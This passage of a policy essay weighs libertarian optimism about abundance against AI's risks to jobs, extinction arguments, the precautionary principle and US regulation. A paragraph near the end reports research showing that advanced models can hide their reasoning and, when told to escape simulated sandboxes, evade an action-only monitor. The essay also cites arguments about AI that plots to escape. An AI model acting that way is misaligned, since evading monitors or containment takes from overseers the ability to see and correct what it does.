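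People could also live on income that doesn't come from work. The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune, in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day work week are the same thing. The total amount of work is the same, since 60 people working five days and 100 people working three days both supply 300 days of work, but in the first case 40 people have no wages. Tabarrok proposes declaring an "AI dividend" and creating more holidays. *Life after work*, an essay by the AI company Mechanize, offers the end of child labor as a precedent, since richer families stopped needing their children's wages. But those children had parents to support them. Adults without work would need to own shares in the new machines or receive payments from the government. Korinek notes that the tax system funding such payments depends on people earning wages.

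This last reply is awkward for libertarians. Richards opposes a universal basic income because it would pay people not to work, and Tupy would probably be wary of one too, judging by his complaint about subsidies. The Daily Economy avoids the problem by saying that if AI became better than people at everything, everything would be free. Korinek rejects this because even cheap resources have prices. Land and energy would still be limited, and a person with no income can't pay even a low price.

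### Britain from 1790 to 1840

Tupy's colleagues at Cato still appeal to history. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, argues that past technologies made lives better, and a Cato event for Follett's *The Grim Old Days* (2026) was meant to dispel the idea that the Industrial Revolution failed ordinary people. Industrialization plainly made ordinary people better off over two centuries, but not in its first few decades.

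The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by 12 percent. He called this period "Engels' pause," after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. England's population roughly doubled over the same years, far outpacing wages, so those decades would fail Tupy and Pooley's test for superabundance.

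Machines weren't the only cause, since war with France and population growth pushed up food prices. Wages eventually caught up. By Allen's figures, they grew faster than output per worker between 1840 and 1900. But a weaver who was 20 in 1790 would have been 70 by 1840. In the Oxford Martin School's *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines, were right to fight back because they weren't going to benefit from them.

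Higgins (2026) offers weavers as a reason for optimism in *Don't Panic*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute that cites Tupy's 2019 column. He reports the historian James Bessen's finding that weavers' wages stagnated for three decades before 1860 and rose substantially over the next three. He attributes the rise to the power loom, which he says factories began adopting around 1860. But Massachusetts mills had been using power looms since the 1810s. The stagnation came after the machine arrived, so this example looks a lot like Engels' pause.

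Higgins has better evidence from the 1980s. Employment in American car manufacturing fell from 1 million in 1979 to 770,000 in 1982, during a recession and a surge of imports. Carmakers automated to compete. Yet national unemployment was lower in mid-1989 (5.3 percent) than ten years earlier (5.9 percent), even though the working-age population had grown by about 13 percent.

### Early evidence on AI and employment

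The most worrying data concern young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. In the November 2025 version of their paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed occupations, after accounting for changes at each employer. The first version, from August, put the fall at 13 percent. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that exposure to AI made little difference to the employment of older workers.

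Brookings contrasts this study with two others. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the Current Population Survey, a government survey with a much smaller sample, and found that unemployment had risen less in occupations with more exposure to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that March, which may explain part of the decline.

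The payroll study and the unemployment study could both be right. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. If companies respond to AI mainly by not hiring beginners, payroll records will show the decline in hiring, but unemployment rates by occupation may not.

None of these studies finds mass unemployment. Tabarrok said in April 2026 that it was too early to conclude that a new Engels' pause had begun, and that all AI had done so far was "increase the number of jobs." The second claim is hard to reconcile with the overall figures. AEI's *The AI Jobs 'Bloodbath' That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026) reported in January that American job growth had dropped from about 175,000 a month to almost nothing, though Moody's Analytics blamed immigration restrictions, tariffs, budget cuts and business uncertainty.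 AEI's *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) describes work by Goldman Sachs economists, who estimate that AI could eventually automate tasks that take up about a quarter of American working hours but largely reject the idea of a job apocalypse.

A shortage of first jobs could do damage that takes years to show up in wages. The American Abundance Index includes an "upskilling" series, which follows a hypothetical worker who starts on entry-level food service pay and gradually moves up to the average wage. Human Progress includes it because people rarely stay in the same job forever. But the worker's gains depend on employers continuing to hire beginners and train them for better-paid jobs.

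## Extinction risk and the case against heavy AI regulation

Some researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. Unlike lost jobs or falling wages, extinction would leave nobody to respond to it. Tupy doesn't seem to have set out a view on this risk. The show notes for New Frontier (2023), a podcast interview with him, list the question "Should we pause AI?" but not his answer.

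Tupy doesn't think progress is guaranteed. "I'm not predicting that things need to work out," he said in The Bill Walton Show's *Marian Tupy Transcript* (2023). He said progress could end because of a massive war, a pandemic much worse than the last one, or a bureaucracy that destroys global capitalism.

When The Atlas Society asked Tupy about climate change, he replied that anyone who calls something an existential threat should have hard data, such as the number of people it kills each year. He said deaths from extreme weather had fallen by 98 percent in a century. AI looks safe so far when judged by yearly deaths, but that measure is a good guide only to hazards that strike often, as storms do. Atomic bombs, for example, had killed nobody by June 1945, two months before the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

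### What failed predictions can show

Tupy's usual example against catastrophism is Paul Ehrlich, who forecast mass starvation and lost his bet with Julian Simon. Applied to AI, the argument would presumably be that experts have confidently predicted disasters that didn't come, so warnings about AI deserve doubt too.

False alarms can also do great harm. Tupy's example is China's one-child policy, which the government boasted had prevented about 400 million births. He says it also left about 120 men for every 100 women and too few young workers to support the old.

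A record of failed predictions is much weaker evidence when the prediction is extinction. Suppose people had issued 20 separate warnings of extinction, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true. Humanity would have had only a 12 percent chance of surviving all 20. Yet anyone alive to check the record would find that all 20 had failed, just as they would if the warnings had been nonsense.

Unlike extinction, the famine Ehrlich forecast would have left billions of people alive to observe it. The failure of his forecast is evidence, but mostly about resources. Simon's reasoning relied on prices, and the price of copper rises long before the copper runs out, which warns people of the shortage. For the argument to carry over to AI, there would have to be a similar warning while there was still time to act.

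Tupy argues that people think the world is worse than it is partly because they evolved to be pessimists. Someone who runs from a rustling bush with nothing behind it wastes a little energy, he told The Bill Walton Show, while someone who ignores a real lion gets eaten. The same reasoning supports caution whenever a false alarm does little harm and a missed threat is fatal. But the one-child policy shows that false alarms can do serious harm, so the argument over AI has to be about how much harm each kind of mistake would actually do.

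### Is fear of AI a fear of knowledge?

The most developed reply to AI doom on Tupy's site, Human Progress, is the 2026 essay *The AI Debate: Extinction Versus Salvation*. Its arguments aren't necessarily Tupy's own. The essay starts with a popular cartoon of a chatbot as a Shoggoth, a monster invented by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, wearing a smiley-face mask. The mask stands for the training that makes a chatbot polite. In Lovecraft's stories, scientists keep uncovering truths that people would have been better off not knowing, and the essayist sees the same fear of knowledge in Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field that studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

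Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. But they do not seem to share Lovecraft's fear of knowledge in general. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe themselves as much keener than the average person on nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and drug development. They are also somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios.

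They object to superintelligence in particular because other technologies "don't think for themselves, or plot ways to escape," and don't build still more powerful technologies. They argue that researchers trying to make AI far smarter than any human will probably succeed, but that current methods give people little control over what such an AI would aim for, and that most of the aims it could end up with would leave no room for humans.

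To show why they don't simply average hopeful and frightening stories, they imagine a forecast that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end that way, but the forecast would still be absurd because it picks one narrow outcome from a huge number. They think a superintelligence that happens to be good for people is a similarly narrow outcome.

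The weak point in the analogy is that AI companies are trying hard to produce AI that is good for people, whereas nobody is trying to produce purple whales. If the companies' training methods reliably work, the outcome isn't random, so it matters much less that the desired outcome is narrow. The disagreement is therefore about how well developers can control an AI's goals, and comparing Yudkowsky to a horror writer doesn't help settle it.

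### The urn of inventions

The essayist next discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial inventions), and some have been gray (mixed or moderately harmful ones). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but people are still inventing new technologies.

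The physicist David Deutsch objects that the contents of the urn aren't fixed. Each white ball, he says, reduces the number of black ones. A civilization with vaccines and good sanitation can survive a germ that would have destroyed an earlier one, so that germ is no longer a black ball.

Deutsch has a point, but it is reassuring only if the danger shrinks fast enough. Suppose the first draw has a 1 percent chance of being black. The table shows what happens if that chance stays the same, and if each white ball reduces it by a hundredth or a tenth of its current value.

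| Effect of each white ball on the danger | Chance of surviving 100 draws | Chance of surviving 500 draws | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Cuts it by a hundredth | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Cuts it by a tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, every white ball makes the next draw safer, as Deutsch says, but civilization still probably ends. His argument shows that doom isn't inevitable, but doom could still be likely.

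The order of the draws matters as well. A vaccine helps only if it arrives before the germ has killed everyone who needs it. People who want to slow down superintelligence while research on controlling it continues are trying to draw certain white balls first, and Deutsch gives no argument against that in his reply. Bostrom's use of "by default" also allows that a civilization could survive a black ball by changing how it handles dangerous technology, and regulation is meant to bring about such changes.

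### Is stagnation deadlier?

The essayist accepts that AI could cause mass death but calls stagnation "an even surer death knell." Deutsch points out that a winter night in Oxford would kill a person without clothes and shelter, so people there depend on a life-support system they built. The essayist extends this argument to asteroids, exploding stars and the expansion of the sun. The dinosaurs died out because they had no defense against asteroids, and humans have recently developed one.

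Over millions of years this is correct, but it is little help in deciding whether to build superintelligence this decade or a few decades later. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) calculated how large the natural risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below that figure and probably below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the natural extinction risk over a ten-year delay would be about 1 in 8,700.

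Only survivors can make this estimate, so it has the same problem as the failed predictions. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues considered this bias and thought it unlikely to change their bounds. The bounds also agree with evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, such as how often other mammal species die out.

Slowing one technology is also different from stagnation. Humans developed asteroid defenses without superintelligence, and medical research would continue during a pause. The essayist would have a stronger case with dangers that people create, such as nuclear war and engineered germs. If those carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year and AI could eliminate them, waiting ten years would add about 1 percentage point of extinction risk, nearly a hundred times as much as the natural dangers would. But AI could also make engineered germs easier to produce, so this benefit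 is far from certain.

### From human intelligence to AI

The essayist concludes that anyone optimistic about human intelligence should also be optimistic about AI. AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity could probably also prevent many other disasters. And if there are moral truths, any general intelligence should be able to discover them, whether it runs on brain cells or silicon.

An AI that could deflect an asteroid would save people only if saving people were among its goals. Knowing moral truths wouldn't guarantee that it had that goal, since a swindler can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept nearly everything the essayist says about the power of intelligence, because their argument depends on that power too.

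Human history also gives reason for concern about AI. Human intelligence has mostly been good for humans, but people wiped out the dodo without bearing it any ill will. Deutsch says the problem of AIs is the same as the problem of humans, who are also dangerous. But people have been able to keep dangerous people in check partly because no individual is vastly more capable than everyone else combined, and a superintelligence might be.

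### Would there be a warning?

Many skeptics of AI existential risk don't rely on optimism about intelligence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that such skepticism is common in the media but that academics have rarely examined it rigorously. Two of the arguments they reconstruct and assess bear directly on regulation.

One of these, the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, made this argument in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus thinks AI poses many real risks and that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.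 That might be a good reason for Congress to spend its time on other things, but it has no bearing on whether the extinction risk is real. Some measures, such as independent testing of models before release, could help with both current harm and extinction risk.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument matters more here, because the checkpoints would provide the early warning that prices provide in Simon's account. The argument, made in an essay in Noema, is that a rogue AI would have to overcome many physical limits, and that researchers would have several natural opportunities to deal with the problem along the way. For example, an AI that needed its own factories and power stations couldn't easily get them without anyone noticing.

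Checkpoints work only if the people at them can see what the models are doing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The models were following instructions, so the experiment is evidence of ability rather than of a wish to escape. Still, that ability is what would make a checkpoint fail, and the institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

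### The cost of waiting and the cost of error

The precautionary principle is the rule that a new technology should be restricted until shown to be safe enough. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is a clear example, since it would impose a moratorium on new AI data centers until strong national safeguards exist.

Tupy doesn't seem to have discussed the principle in connection with AI, but his remarks on The Bill Walton Show suggest he would dislike it. He said people must be able "to have a go without having to ask somebody else for permission." He also told the story of a Roman inventor who brought unbreakable glass to the emperor and said he had told nobody else about it. In the story, the emperor had the inventor executed so that the invention would die with him.

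According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suspects that the principle appeals to people because they hate losses more than they enjoy gains. They notice the harm a technology might do and overlook the benefits they give up by restricting it. The benefits of AI could be enormous. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented, equal to 0.75 percent of the eight billion people now alive. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the required reduction would be 3.75 points.

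Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a delay would halve it should therefore accept the delay in both cases, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should reject it in both. The argument for delay becomes much stronger if it counts future generations, whom extinction would prevent from living. It becomes weaker if a delay in one country moves the work to a less careful one, because people would then lose the benefits without being any safer.

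Restrictions can be dangerous too. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky proposed that governments track all the specialized chips used to train AI, be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. The precautionary principle, strictly applied, would also forbid that policy, because nobody can show that it is safe. Governments can't use the principle to choose between two risky options. They need estimates of the risks, even if rough, and an argument about which mistakes they could correct afterward.

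### Cato's position and current US policy

Tupy's colleagues at the Cato Institute have been more direct about AI than he has. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, argues that there are better ways to balance the risks of technology than shutting down innovation. Two weeks later, *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (Schlott, 2026) quoted Rikki Schlott as being suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate about an issue." Sudden passion is a good reason to check the evidence, but people can also get swept up in concern about a real danger.

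Other Cato writers make clear that they want some rules. Juan Londono, a Cato technology policy analyst, writes in the *Washington Examiner* that a light touch means avoiding rigid rules that could smother AI before people fully understand its benefits. In *The AI Future*, Frazier (2026) recommends "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance," in which lawmakers would presumably adjust the rules as they learn. This approach is sensible for most uses of AI. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a hiring program discriminates, victims can sue and legislators can amend the law. The approach is much less suited to a mistake that causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct it.

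The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World’s Next Tech Revolution* argues that rules based on a model's size or the computing power used to train it favor large companies, because startups can least afford to comply. The effect depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would exempt most startups and give companies a reason to find the more efficient methods hoped for in the article.

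Recent events give more support to Cato's worry about government power. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

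This is close to the arrangement Tupy complains about, in which an inventor needs the ruler's consent and can't know in advance how to get it. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected speech. Even someone who wants strict controls on superintelligence should share part of this concern. Companies would know what they have to prove if the government published a safety test and allowed appeals, whereas unexplained orders mainly give them a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

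People who share Tupy's enthusiasm for abundance disagree about how much to restrict AI. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to the risk and disruption of market capitalism. That may be true of some supporters of a ban, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares, who welcome most disruptive technologies and think humanity could one day build superintelligence safely, given much more time.

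Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, holds a position between the two. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he took seriously the possibility that superintelligence would arrive soon, but thought most proposals for governing it were premature. He preferred layered technical defenses, private oversight and other measures that people are unlikely to regret however AI develops. His approach has the least downside if the danger turns out to be small, but if the danger is large and arrives quickly, waiting for a clearer picture could leave too little time for stronger measures.

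In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono writes that members elected in November want heavy-handed AI rules, but that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that says it prefers a light touch. He thinks this leaves room for a modest law that deals with the main concerns.
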